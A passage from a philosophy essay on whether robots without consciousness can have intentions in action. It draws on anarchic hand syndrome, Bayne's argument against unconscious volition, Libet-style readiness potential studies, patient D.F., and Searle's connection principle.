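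A further question is whether practical knowledge has to be experienced. Andreou (2012), in *Agency and Awareness*, discusses a version of Anscombe's test in which the answer "I didn't realise" shows that an action was unintentional if the person had no conscious goal related to it and no conscious awareness of it. But people know many things they are not currently experiencing, such as their own address. Schwenkler's three conditions require knowledge that comes from the right place but do not mention experience, so access consciousness might be enough. A delivery robot could report where it is going, and why, by consulting its plan instead of its cameras. Whether that report would express knowledge depends on whether the plan means anything to the robot, which is again the question of original intentionality.

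Zhang and Varshney would reject the robot's claim. They argue that people learn to give reasons among others who can understand and challenge them, and that AI systems lack the consciousness to take part in this. But they assume this lack of consciousness without arguing for it. Their social requirement is also hard to reconcile with one of Anscombe's examples. She ascribed an intention to a cat that slinks along the ground because it is stalking a bird, though no cat can give its reasons to anybody. McDowell accepts the example and calls such animals "proto-rational".

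### "This intention" and "my arm"

Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues against Searle from Searle's own starting point. A robot raising its arm differs from somebody else lifting the robot's arm, just as it does for a person. Hauser concludes that either robots have intentions, or intention is not what separates actions from mere movements. Searle could reply that the robot raises its arm only in the as-if sense in which a thermostat perceives the temperature. Hauser denies this, arguing that the difference lies in the robot's internal workings and not in how people describe it. But an internal difference need not be an intention, as a thermostat's wiring shows.

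To have an intention in action, a robot would need a state with the right content. Searle's formula for that content, "this intention in action causes my arm to go up", refers to the intention itself and to its owner. On Pacherie's account, it doesn't take much for an intention to refer to itself. A robot arm that reaches for a cup and corrects its path using feedback from that same reach might have a state that refers to itself, provided that its states are about anything at all.

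Referring to the owner is a separate matter. John Perry made the issue famous with a story about following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag. He knew all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the bag only when he realised "I am making a mess". Many philosophers concluded that action requires first-person content, which no description or name can replace.

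Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny this in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). They describe an agent with only third-person beliefs and desires and a stock of actions it can perform. When something it wants done matches an action in the stock, it performs that action. It doesn't have to work out that it is the one who should act, because the stock contains only its own actions. The pacer seems to act in a similar way, since his intention moves his legs without his having to identify them as his. Perry's story shows that a first-person thought can change what someone does, but not that every action needs one.

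Moral agency may require more than action does. Miguel Ángel Sebastián argues that to be responsible for an action, an agent must be aware of it as its own, and that this awareness requires first-person representation. He leaves open whether such representation requires consciousness. If Sebastián is right about responsibility, and Cappelen and Dever are right about action, a system could be the source of what it does without being morally responsible for it.

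## The anarchic hand: purposeful movement the person does not own

*The anarchic hand* (Della Sala, 2005) describes a dinner with a neurological patient, Mrs GP, and her family. While they were discussing her condition, her left hand picked up some leftover fish bones and put them into her mouth. A little later, while she was begging the hand not to embarrass her any more, it grabbed the ice cream her brother was licking. She tried to intervene with her other hand, and the ice cream fell on the floor. Mrs GP apologised profusely and said that the hand had a mind of its own.

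Her condition is anarchic hand syndrome. The hand makes smooth, complex movements that seem to have a goal, but the patient doesn't intend them and can't hold them back. Taking an ice cream from somebody who is licking it requires a good deal of guidance, probably including a readiness to correct the movement, which Frankfurt thought was the mark of action. Yet few people would call Mrs GP the source of the grab. Premise 1 of the argument for "no" seems to explain why, since it requires an intention in action of one's own, but it leaves open what makes an intention one's own.

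### What patients report

Many doctors use the name "alien hand" instead. Della Sala reserves that name for patients who feel the hand is not part of their body. Patients with an anarchic hand know it is theirs and disown only what it does. *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* (Moghib, Shivashankar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 cases, including both kinds. The earliest patient it mentions, whom Goldstein described in 1908, was a 57-year-old woman whose left hand once grabbed her throat. A 39-year-old man called his left hand "evil" because it pushed the cup away when he tried to drink.

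Patients restrain the hand by sitting on it, wedging it between their legs or putting it under a blanket. One 80-year-old man asked for someone to tie his arm to the bed. Another of Della Sala's patients, Mrs GC, hit her hand and talked to it angrily.

The usual causes of anarchic hand are strokes, tumours and degenerative diseases, and sometimes surgery on the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Della Sala's explanation focuses on the supplementary motor area, which lies on the inner surface of each frontal lobe. In an experiment he cites, monkeys pressed the same buttons in the same order either from memory or by following lights. Cells in this area were more active when the monkeys worked from memory, while cells in the premotor cortex, further out to the side, were more active when they followed the lights. He suggests that damage to the supplementary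 motor area lets whatever is in front of the opposite hand trigger its movements. Most of the 39 cases he and his colleagues reviewed had damage in or near this region. Mrs GC also had damage to the corpus callosum. Della Sala, Marchetti and Spinnler proposed in *Right-sided anarchic (alien) hand a longitudinal study* that callosal damage alone produces only an acute form of the condition, while the chronic form requires frontal damage as well.

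More recent work puts less weight on any single area. Pacella, Bertagnoli and colleagues (2024), in *Anarchy in the brain*, compared three patients and found that all three had damaged connections between and within the hemispheres, but no damaged area of grey matter in common. Three patients are too few to establish a general rule, but the finding fits the idea that the brain areas controlling the hand are disconnected from much of the rest of the brain.

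### Whose goal is it?

The grab could have come from an intention that Mrs GP had but did not experience. Pacella and colleagues come close to this view when they describe the syndrome as a deficit in the awareness of motor intention, in which patients are unaware, when the intention to move arises, that they are its source. The neurologist Todd Feinberg suggested instead that one individual can have two consciousnesses, in which case the goal might belong to a second mind. Della Sala rejects the anatomical theory behind this suggestion, which attributes the syndrome to a severed corpus callosum. The theory predicts that right-handed people will only ever have an anarchic left hand, but some have an anarchic right hand.

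Bayne (2024), in *Against Unconscious Volition*, argues that the goal guiding the hand is not anyone's intention. He defines a "volition" as a representation that starts and guides behaviour and belongs to the agent, which is roughly what Searle calls an intention in action. Unlike a belief or a plan, which a person can keep while asleep, a volition exists only while it is active. Bayne accepts that something in the patient represents a goal, and that the patient probably does not experience it as a volition, but he thinks this representation is too isolated to be one. For example, one patient's hand lifted a cup of tea to her lips although she knew the tea was too hot to drink.

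Bayne develops this into a general argument:

1. Volition belongs to the person as a whole, not to one of the person's parts.
2. Whatever belongs to the person as a whole must be able to contribute to central coordinating agency.
3. Only conscious representations can contribute to central coordinating agency.
4. So unconscious volitions are not possible.

The phrase "central coordinating agency" comes from the philosopher Ian Phillips. In Bayne's sense, a representation contributes to such agency by coming into rational contact with the person's judgements, intentions and desires.

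Bayne considers the first step self-evident. You decide to walk along a beach, but parts of you perform the computations that steer you between the boulders. The anarchic hand makes the step more persuasive because it shows movement guided by only part of a person.

For the second step, he argues that there are two standard ways to separate what belongs to a person from what belongs to a part, one by coordination and the other by consciousness. He would be assuming his conclusion if he used consciousness, so he uses coordination. Buehler's conjecture about guidance also appeals to coordination and does not mention experience.

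The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Bayne supports with evidence about perception. Sensory information that a person does not experience can speed up or slow down their thinking, but they need conscious access to the information to reason with it. As Ned Block puts it, experience seems to "grease the wheels" of access. Bayne thinks the same holds for volition.

The step from perception to volition is questionable. Perceptual information must reach a person's reasoning to be of use there, whereas a volition can result from reasoning. Davidson's cook, who adds spice without thinking about why, has an intention that fits his beliefs and desires because they produced it. He would presumably stop if told the jar contained soap. That looks like rational contact, and it is not obvious that he must also experience the intention.

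If Bayne is right, his view gives a second argument that non-conscious systems are never sources. Someone could reject premise 3, which ties original intentionality to consciousness, and still agree with Bayne that a goal in a non-conscious system would never be the system's own.

### Doughnuts, pacing and a forgotten child

Ordinary people also do things they disapprove of. Someone who has given up sugar may "find themselves" reaching for a doughnut at an office party. Bayne distinguishes this from an anarchic hand for two reasons. The person experiences the reach as their own, which is why it is embarrassing. The reach is also flexible, since they would hold back if told that the doughnut was poisonous or that resisting it would earn them a million dollars. As far as Bayne knows, neither would stop an anarchic hand.

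Bayne cites no experiment on this, and the isolation may not be complete. One woman in Moghib and colleagues' review could stop her hand for a few seconds when she directed her attention to the left side of her visual field. The movements also don't always begin with the sight or touch of an object, as Bayne says they do. *The Role of White Matter Disconnection* (Pacella, Ricciardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 71-year-old woman whose left hand interfered when she started to do something with her right, and whose left arm sometimes floated upwards. Bayne's argument can accommodate these cases because it requires only that the movements be largely cut off from what the patient wants.

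The man who paces while lost in thought is a more serious problem, because he may not seem to experience any intention to pace. Bayne agrees that the pacing belongs to the man, who would surely stop if he noticed a venomous snake in the corner. But Bayne denies that the experience is missing. He thinks the man has a background awareness of pacing that he doesn't attend to. This is possible but hard to check, because if the man later says he had no idea he was pacing, Bayne can reply that the awareness was faint and left no memory. Bayne makes a similar suggestion about long-distance lorry drivers who "come to" and can't recall the last stretch of road. The snake example supports only the claim that the pacing is integrated with what the man knows, and doesn't show whether he experiences an intention to pace.

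Skill raises the same difficulty, since some philosophers and psychologists claim that experts have little or no awareness of what they are doing. Bayne answers that practice lets people act in larger units. A beginner has to attend to how the right leg moves, while an expert treats a longer sequence as a single action. The expert no longer has a separate volition to move the leg, but the volition for the whole sequence is still conscious. This answer seems plausible for deliberate performances, in which experts can usually say what they are doing.

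Action slips might seem to show that conscious volitions can be badly integrated too, but Bayne replies that consciousness makes integration possible without guaranteeing it. In his example, a father called Pete usually drops his son at kindergarten before work. One summer day the kindergarten is closed, so Pete has to look after the boy at the office. Preoccupied with work, he parks and walks away, leaving his son asleep in the hot car, where the boy dies. Pete was aware of parking and walking, but his knowledge that his son was in the back did not become an active thought when it was needed. Bayne says Pete would not have left the boy if it had.

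Della Sala's work describes a stranger case of poor integration. Patients with damage to the supplementary motor area on both sides of the brain may use whatever objects they see. One man peeled and ate an apple during an examination. He said that he was perhaps a bit hungry, that he thought the apple was the examiner's, and that he was eating it "because it is here". Unlike Mrs GP, he did not disown what his hands were doing. But his belief that the apple was the examiner's did not stop him, just as Mrs GP's embarrassment did not stop her hand. If he experienced the eating as his own, as his answers suggest, then a person can experience an action as their own without integrating it with what they know.

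### Libet's clock

Alfred Mele and David Rosenthal think volitions can be conscious or unconscious, and both have used the same experiment to support this view. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked people to flex their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a rapidly rotating clock dial. After each movement, they reported where the dial had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes such movements. The readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before spontaneous movements, and the reported urge came some 350 milliseconds later, about 200 milliseconds before the movement.

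Libet concluded that the brain usually begins a voluntary act unconsciously. Rosenthal takes the readiness potential to be a volition, or its basis in the brain, that is unconscious at first and then becomes conscious. Mele argues that the result does not threaten free will once one accepts that "proximal intentions", his term for intentions to act now, need not be conscious. Peter Carruthers argues, more radically, that the way human minds are built does not support conscious will, although he does not claim that conscious will is impossible in principle.

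Rosenthal also argues on theoretical grounds that no mental state is conscious by nature. He holds that a state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in it, and the state could exist without that thought. Bayne replies that being conscious "of" a state might be like smiling a smile, which involves no separate act directed at the smile. He adds that the most scientific versions of the theory describe relations between computational states in the brain, and that nothing follows from these about the volitions of a whole person. Rosenthal's argument therefore depends on a disputed theory of consciousness.

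The experiment now looks less helpful to either side. *What Is the Readiness Potential?* (Schurger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the noise is about ten times as strong as the signal, so researchers can't see the potential clearly in a single movement. They have to line up more than 30 recordings at the moment of movement and average them, and they use only stretches of recording that end in a movement.

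This procedure can produce a slope even if nothing begins where the slope begins. In the model that Schurger and colleagues favour, a quantity *x* changes according to the equation

dx = (I − kx) dt + cξ√dt

Here *I* is a steady, weak push towards moving, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, *ξ* is random noise, and *c* sets the size of the noise. At first *x* rises to around *I/k*, then it drifts up and down at random until it crosses a threshold and the person moves. Because every recording ends just after a crossing, *x* was usually higher shortly before the movement than a second earlier. The average across recordings therefore rises smoothly, as the readiness potential does. Averaging the water level just before each wave spills over a sea wall would give a similar curve, so the start of the rise need not mark a decision.

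On this account, the decision happens at the threshold, close to the time when Libet's participants said they felt the urge. Rosenthal would then have no early unconscious volition to point to. Mele had noticed a related gap in the evidence. Researchers looked only at trials that ended in movement, so they did not know how often the readiness potential occurs without movement. He suggested that the potential might be an urge rather than an intention.

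Recent experiments mostly favour a late decision. In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues had 15 people look at pictures that changed either when they pressed a key or automatically after a similar delay. Classifiers could tell the two conditions apart very well about 100 milliseconds before the change, but not reliably any earlier. One reviewer warned that such a small sample could have hidden weaker early signals. Another noted that the conditions differed in whether people moved, not only in whether they intended to.

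Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) looked at awareness more directly in *Probing for intentions*. Their participants pressed a key whenever they liked after about three seconds, unless a tone sounded first. If it did, they had to stop themselves and say whether they had already been preparing to move. Earlier studies had found more of a build-up before the answer "yes". When Gavenas and colleagues excluded the trials in which people pressed the key despite the tone, the build-up was unrelated to the answers. The apparent link returned when they put those trials back among the "yes" trials.

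Some researchers think the potential is more than a by-product of averaging. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) had 36 people press buttons at their own pace, varied how predictable the resulting sensations were, and linked the potential to people's predictions of those sensations. *Tuning into the brain* (2025), an analysis of five earlier experiments, proposes that people draw on the potential when they report an intention, and that in some experiments it may even trigger the report. If so, the reports are not a neutral record of when an intention arose. *The performance of mind* (2026) adds that Libet's participants had consciously decided to move before the potential began, by agreeing to do the task, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late.

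Schurger and colleagues also mention a result that may fit Bayne's view less well. People who moved a wrist under hypnosis, without a conscious intention, still had a normal readiness potential on average. This doesn't prove that they had an unconscious volition, since the potential may not reflect a volition at all, and similar build-ups occur even in crayfish. Libet's experiment therefore gives Mele and Rosenthal little support, but rejecting it as evidence doesn't show that every volition is conscious.

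### Posting a card without seeing the slot

Bayne's third step is easier to test on people who can use visual information that they can't report. The best-known is a woman researchers call D.F. Carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988 left her unable to recognise shapes, though she could still see colours and textures. In *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them* (1991), Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues showed her a slot set at different angles. She made large errors when they asked her to hold a card at the same angle as the slot, but when they asked her to post the card through it, she turned the card correctly as she reached. She also opened her fingers to suit the width of a block she was about to pick up, but could not show the width with her finger and thumb.

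So far, this is what Bayne would predict, even though information that D.F. apparently did not experience guided her action. She knew that she was posting a card and meant to do it. The angle of the slot helped her carry out that conscious intention, much as unnoticed computations help a walker between boulders. She could use such information for little else. She could not report the angle or match it, and in a later experiment her grip no longer suited a block's width if she had to wait two seconds after last seeing it.

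The data are disputed. Thomas Schenk reported in 2012 that D.F.'s grip stopped matching the size of a block she saw in a mirror when there was no real block to grasp. He suggested that she had been relying on touch. Goodale, Milner and their colleagues then varied the width of the block she saw while the block she felt stayed the same width. Her grip still followed the width she saw, which she could not have learned by touch. How much she failed to experience is also uncertain. Phillips has argued that people with blindsight, who respond to objects in a part of the visual field where they say they see nothing, may have faint conscious vision that they are reluctant to report. D.F. might likewise have had some experience of the slot that was too poor for the matching task.

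Studies of automatic behaviour offer a possible exception to Bayne's rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by John Bargh and colleagues in which cues gave people the goal of doing a task accurately, which they pursued without being aware of it. A goal that shapes a whole task seems better integrated than the angle of D.F.'s slot. But the participants knew they were doing the task, and other researchers have failed to replicate several well-known results of this kind. These studies are therefore a poor reason to reject Bayne's third step.

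Even if all the evidence about D.F. is sound, it can't settle whether information must be experienced to contribute to central coordination. The information about the slot was unexperienced, but it was also cut off from report, memory and most other uses, and either fact could explain why it did not contribute. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to find someone with unexperienced information that was widely available for reasoning and report. They would have trouble recognising such a person, because they normally take this availability as evidence of experience. The lack of a human counterexample is therefore weak evidence that experience is necessary.

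### From unconscious states to non-conscious systems

Bayne's argument is about unconscious states in people who are otherwise conscious. The hand's goal is isolated from the conscious wishes of a person who can complain about it. A non-conscious system has no conscious wishes for a goal to be isolated from. The argument applies to such a system only if the third step holds for every possible kind of mind.

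Bayne concludes, without restriction, that volition is essentially conscious, but his evidence concerns what humans can do with information they do not experience. He says the view he opposes would allow that volition must be conscious in some cognitive architectures and can't be conscious in others. He doesn't concede that this is so, but evidence from humans can't rule it out, because it comes from only one kind of architecture.

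Bayne could close the gap by taking "conscious" to mean access-conscious. The third step would then be close to true by definition, but a delivery robot might count as conscious. He sets this option aside because he is talking about experience. He therefore needs a reason why experience is necessary for coordination, and Block's remark that experience greases the wheels implies only that it helps.

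Suppose two kitchen robots each have a central planner that stores the robot's instructions, its battery level and a record that the tea is too hot to serve. In the first robot, the arm grabs any cup the camera detects, even after the planner has sent a command to stop. In the second, the record about the tea stops the arm, and a more urgent job can postpone the reach. Only the first robot has something like an anarchic arm, and this difference does not depend on whether either robot feels anything.

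Bayne could reply that the second robot has coordination but not coordinating agency, because it is only a larger mechanism made of parts. He would then have to say what turns a coordinated collection of parts into an agent. He could answer that experience does, but he already set aside using experience to separate persons from parts because that assumed his conclusion. If he answers that better coordination does, engineers could in principle build a robot that has it.

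The anarchic hand is therefore good evidence that integration matters. An intention in action is a system's own only if it responds to the system's other goals and to what the system has recorded about the world. The second kitchen robot meets this condition to a small degree. It may still lack intentions, since its record about the tea may mean something only to its engineers, but the anarchic hand is not evidence for this worry about borrowed content.

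## A robot without experience: whether intentions need consciousness

Suppose a team of computer scientists asks some philosophers to help it build a robot. The team can give the robot any capacity the philosophers ask for except consciousness. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) uses this thought experiment to ask whether the robot could be a moral agent, which she defines as "a genuine source of moral action". She thinks it could. She begins with action in general and claims that the robot could have beliefs, desires and intentions. If she is right, the argument for "no" has a false conclusion. Companies may also be non-conscious agents, but they have conscious members, whereas nothing in Semler's robot is conscious.

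### What a desire does and how it feels

Semler starts from the standard theory, which explains intentional action by beliefs, desires and intentions, and asks whether any of these has to feel like something.

Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country. She relies on this belief when she packs her passport for a trip to Zurich, but having the belief doesn't feel like anything. The leading theories treat a belief as an internal representation, a pattern in behaviour that makes sense to an interpreter, or a state with the right causes and effects, and none of these has to involve a feeling.

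Desire is a harder case, because wanting something often does feel like something. Some philosophers tie desire to the pleasure of enjoying a thing or looking forward to it. Semler objects that if getting what one wants causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire, since causes are distinct from their effects. This objection is weaker if the pleasure lies in looking forward to the thing. Her examples are more persuasive. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any particular feeling, and the same is true of her further desire to share what she knows. On the more popular view, a state is a desire if its role is to combine with beliefs to produce action.

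When Ambre raises her arm on purpose, the arm may feel heavy, but Semler denies that intending to raise it feels like anything. Dardis, who thinks intentions in action are at least sometimes conscious, might disagree about Ambre, but Semler's argument requires only that some intentions lack a feeling. If intending means having a plan, as Michael Bratman holds, it has more to do with working out means to ends than with feelings.

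Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious, though, so to extend the conclusion to a robot, Semler needs her claim that a state is an intention because of the job it does. If that claim is right, a robot has an intention whenever one of its states does the same job, and the engineers can build it to have such a state.

Semler's robot would need to do a great deal, because she grants that a moral agent must have access consciousness. It would resemble the kitchen robot that leaves the hot tea alone, not the one whose arm doesn't respond to the planner.

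A robot that behaved just like a person but had no experience would resemble a philosophical zombie. In David Chalmers's well-known version, a zombie is an exact physical copy of a conscious person but has no experience. If such a creature is possible, the physical facts about a person do not guarantee experience, so physicalism is false. Semler uses a looser version, a creature that works as a human does but may be made of something else. When it touches a hot stove, it screams and pulls its hand back without feeling pain. The looser version is the relevant one here because a robot is not a physical copy of a person. Someone who thinks Chalmers's zombies are impossible can still believe that a robot could behave like a person and feel nothing.

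Semler would say that a zombie reaching for a cup of tea has everything the standard theory requires for an intention to drink. But someone who thinks that states need experience to be about anything will say that nothing inside the zombie is about the tea. Imagining the zombie more vividly won't settle this disagreement. The sceptic needs a reason why experience should matter to aboutness, and John Searle tried to give one.

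### The sleeper and the robot

Searle (1990) defends the connection principle in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*. The principle says that every unconscious intentional state must be accessible to consciousness in principle. His argument runs as follows, with its gaps filled in roughly as Ludwig (1993) suggests in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*.

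1. Every intentional state presents its object under some aspect. Someone who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H2O, although water is H2O.
2. Facts about behaviour and neurons do not amount to an aspect. A person who wants water and a person who wants H2O may reach for the same glass, and a complete list of which neurons fired would not say under which aspect they wanted it.
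3. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing of it exists except neurons and their activity.
4. Unconscious mental states nevertheless have aspects. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, even if she has no idea that it was the tallest structure in the world in 1900.
5. So the aspect of her belief must come from its relation to something else. The only candidate is the conscious thought that her brain could produce.
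6. So an unconscious intentional state is a possible conscious thought.

The principle allows people to have intentions while they are asleep. If the woman means to catch the seven o'clock train, she has that prior intention all night, because her brain can produce the conscious thought of catching it. The pacer's unconscious intention in action counts as an intention for the same reason.

Searle contrasts these states with what he calls the deep unconscious, which could never become conscious. Linguists, for example, often say that speakers represent rules of grammar that introspection could never reveal. Searle thinks there are no such representations, and that the brain simply works in a certain way, as it does when it regulates the heartbeat.

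Every state of Semler's robot would belong to the deep unconscious, since the robot has no conscious thoughts for those states to produce. A better memory or planner would not change this. So on Searle's view the robot has no intentions even while it is making tea, although a sleeping woman who is experiencing nothing does have them.

Searle conceded that the argument was "explanatory though not demonstrative". Step 5 works only if there is no other candidate, and a critic may suspect that he didn't look hard enough. Ludwig finds a deeper problem in the claim that neurons are not enough for an aspect. Searle believes that neural activity causes all mental facts, including conscious thoughts. If he means only that nobody could deduce an aspect from a description of neurons, that is true of both conscious and unconscious thoughts, and neurons might still produce aspects in both. If he means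 that neurons can't produce aspects at all, then conscious thoughts have no aspects either. And if he means that neurons can produce aspects only with the help of consciousness, he has assumed what he set out to prove.

Ludwig still thinks the principle is true. He would defend it by asking what makes an unconscious state one person's rather than another's. He later argued that nothing does unless the state could produce a conscious state in somebody. This argument would support both premise 3 and the words "of one's own" in premise 1. But the anarchic hand suggests that a state belongs to the system whose other goals and information it responds to. A robot could own its states in that sense, so Ludwig would have to explain why that kind of ownership is not enough.

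The example of the sleeping woman raises a separate problem. González-Castán (1999) argues in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality* that if only neurons are at work in her, she has something that could cause a conscious belief, but she does not have an unconscious belief. Similarly, a seed can cause a tree without being a tree. Searle partly accepted this when he wrote that to talk of unconscious mental states is to talk of the brain's causal powers.

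This may not matter much for a plan to catch a train, which has nothing to do until the woman wakes up. But an intention in action has to work immediately. The pacer's intention moves his legs while it is unconscious, so if its aspect exists only in a thought it might produce later, the aspect can't be what moves them. Dunlop (2000), in *Searle's unconscious mind*, argues more generally that Searle's unconscious states lack the aspects they would need to explain behaviour. Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, likewise finds Searle's argument incompatible with unconscious mental causes. If they are right, the pacer is more like the robot than Searle can admit. In both, a physical state with no aspect of its own guides the legs, though the pacer, unlike the robot, might notice what he is doing.

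### What "accessible in principle" means

Some unconscious states can't in fact become conscious, perhaps because of repression or brain damage. Searle wanted to count these as mental, so he required only that a state be accessible to consciousness in principle. He imagined people with a desire for water that some blockage always keeps out of consciousness. He thought they still had the desire because their brains were in the state that produces conscious thirst in everyone else.

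Ned Block replied with an example from pronunciation. Many English speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". They seem to follow a rule that drops the sound in nouns made from verbs ending in "ng". When told that "to bling" means to look under tables, they call a person who does it a "blinger", without the hard "g". Nobody is aware of applying the rule. Block then imagines people who are more conscious than we are. They have the same brain state as we do when they apply the rule, but they are aware of applying it. By Searle's reasoning, the rule is accessible in principle to us too, and a blockage merely keeps us from being aware of it. Block could tell the same story about any state in the deep unconscious, so Searle's principle would not exclude any of them.

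The story seems to work for robots too. Suppose one robot has no experience, and a second has the same circuits for planning a reach, plus whatever it takes to be conscious of the plan. The first robot's plan would then be accessible in principle. Searle could answer that his thirsty people have other conscious thoughts, whereas the first robot has none. But that would be a new requirement, which he would need to justify.

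Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, look for a version of the principle that is both plausible and worth disputing. If the principle means only that we can conceive of an unconscious state being conscious, nobody needs to disagree. They imagine a pill that makes people aware of their own grammatical processing, and note that nothing in linguistics rules it out. If the principle means that some other state with the same content could be conscious, linguists already satisfy it, because they consciously think about the rules of grammar in their work. So the principle has to mean that the very same state could have been conscious.

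That version is hard to defend, because becoming conscious can change a state's effects, and those effects help determine what kind of state it is. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, your wrong guesses tend to share its first letter and number of syllables. The word is already affecting you, but it affects you quite differently once you remember it. Perhaps no tip-of-the-tongue state could have been a state of remembering the word, just as some shouts could not have been whispers. Even one such case would refute this version of the principle.

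None of this shows that a robot without experience can have intentions. Fodor and Lepore find it plausible that "intentional zombies", creatures that have intentional states but cannot have conscious ones, are impossible. They say that cognitive psychology doesn't need such creatures because, as far as anyone knows, all the unconscious states it studies belong to beings that are sometimes conscious. But they also complain that Searle never explains why consciousness, rather than something else, should determine whether a state has content.

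### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Supporters of phenomenal intentionality offer the explanation Fodor and Lepore found missing. They hold that experiences are about things by their nature, and that other states get their content from experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three versions of this view.

- **Weak:** some intentional states get their content from experience alone.
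- **Moderate:** all intentional states either get their content from experience alone or depend at least partly on states that do. Most supporters accept this version.
- **Strong:** there is no intentionality except the kind that experience provides. Angela Mendelovici defends this version, and Kriegel (2013) thinks it was common among the followers of Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century.

The weak version does not count against the example of Semler's robot. The moderate and strong versions do, but as usually stated they cover only actual intentional states, and the robot is hypothetical. If somebody built it, supporters of these two versions would have to either deny that its states had content or give up the generalisation. To justify the denial, they would need to argue that only experience could provide content.

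Even if the best-known argument for phenomenal intentionality succeeds completely, it shows only that experience is enough for content. It doesn't establish premise 3, that experience is necessary for content. Horgan and Tienson (2002) ask the reader to imagine a creature whose experiences have always been exactly like the reader's own. It might be a brain in a vat, with a computer supplying its sensations. When the reader seems to see a picture hanging crooked, so does the creature, and its experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of it. Horgan and Tienson conclude that experience alone can determine what a state is about. They extend this to beliefs, though Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, doubt that experience determines even the beliefs closest to perception.

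A better argument for premise 3 starts from the definiteness of people's thoughts. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a collection of undetached rabbit parts. Whatever causes a person to think of one is also an instance of the other, and a Martian who knew every physical fact about Earth might be unable to tell which the person had in mind. Yet someone who thinks that rabbits have tails is plainly thinking about rabbits. Horgan and Tienson say that the two thoughts differ in what it is like to have them. A robot that felt nothing would lack this difference, so if it chased a rabbit, there would be no fact about whether it was trying to catch a rabbit or a collection of undetached rabbit parts.

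Theories based on function are attempts to explain what a mental state is about without appealing to experience. The paper *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) uses Ruth Millikan's theory to answer Searle. For Millikan, the function of a heart is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise, because pumping kept hearts in existence. Roughly, a state in a frog's brain that triggers its tongue is about food, because triggering the tongue helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. The state can therefore be inaccurate, as when the frog snaps at a pellet, and none of this requires the frog to feel anything.

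Evolutionary function rules out some interpretations of a mental state, but not all. It can't settle whether a frog's state represents a fly or a collection of fly parts, because the frog's ancestors never ate a fly without also eating its parts. Horgan and Tienson entirely reject theories that base content on evolutionary function, arguing that a brain in a vat with the right experiences would have thoughts whatever its history. A follower of Millikan can deny this, but most people would probably find that hard to accept.

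The argument from rabbits works only if thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about rabbit parts, and if the difference doesn't come only from the words or images that go through one's head. Horgan and Tienson say that the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" feels different depending on whether one reads it as describing the relatives or the visit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a sceptic's experiment on himself. When he first had the thought that George Bush was President, he noticed sounds and images from a speech on television. After doodling and wandering around the room, he had the same thought again and noticed nothing like them.

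This view also commits its defenders to dualism. If all the physical facts leave open what a person is thinking about, and experience settles it, then the physical facts must leave the person's experience open too. Someone who believes that the brain fixes experience has to accept that some physical facts settle what a person is thinking about, and then needs to explain why the physical facts about a robot could not do the same for the robot.

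It is also unclear how definite an intention in action has to be. A person picking up a cup of tea has to grip it and lift it without spilling. The movement is the same whether their intention is about the cup or about a collection of cup parts. So even if a robot's states were less definite than a person's thoughts, they might be definite enough to guide its hand to a cup.

### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

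Five minutes ago, you probably believed that monkeys like bananas, although you weren't thinking about monkeys. That belief was not an experience, so supporters of phenomenal intentionality have to explain where its content came from. Mendelovici and Galen Strawson deny that it had any. On their view, what people call a belief is only a readiness to have thoughts with content. Searle also treats the belief as a readiness, but he says it has the content of the thoughts it could produce. Christopher Peacocke objected that believing involves more than this readiness. A man might sincerely think egalitarian thoughts whenever the subject comes up and still treat women as inferior, and it would be natural to say that he has sexist beliefs he is unaware of. Belief seems to depend partly on behavior, which a robot can have as well.

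Other supporters say that unconscious states get their content from their links with conscious ones. Uriah Kriegel instead proposes that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it. This imaginary being is perfectly rational and knows every fact about experience and the physical world.

These repairs create a difficulty for premise 2, which requires an intention in action to have original intentionality. If only experiences have content of their own, the pacer's unconscious intention has to borrow its content, and premise 2 would then imply that he is not the source of his pacing. Premise 2 could be revised to let an agent's unconscious states borrow content from the agent's own experiences, but not from anyone else's. The pacer would then count as the source of his pacing, while the robot still would not count as the source of its actions. Kriegel can't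 use this revision, because on his account the pacer's intention borrows its content from an ideal interpreter, who is not the pacer. It is also unclear why that interpreter should ascribe an intention to the pacer but not to a robot that behaves just as sensibly, unless the robot's lack of experience is itself a reason not to.

States that never become conscious raise a similar problem. D.F. could post a card through a slot but could not report the slot's angle, so she seems to have had a state that used information about the angle to guide her hand. Mendelovici would deny that this state was about the angle, and so would Searle if the state could never have become conscious. Both could still agree with the neuroscientists about everything the state did.

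### Moral zombies

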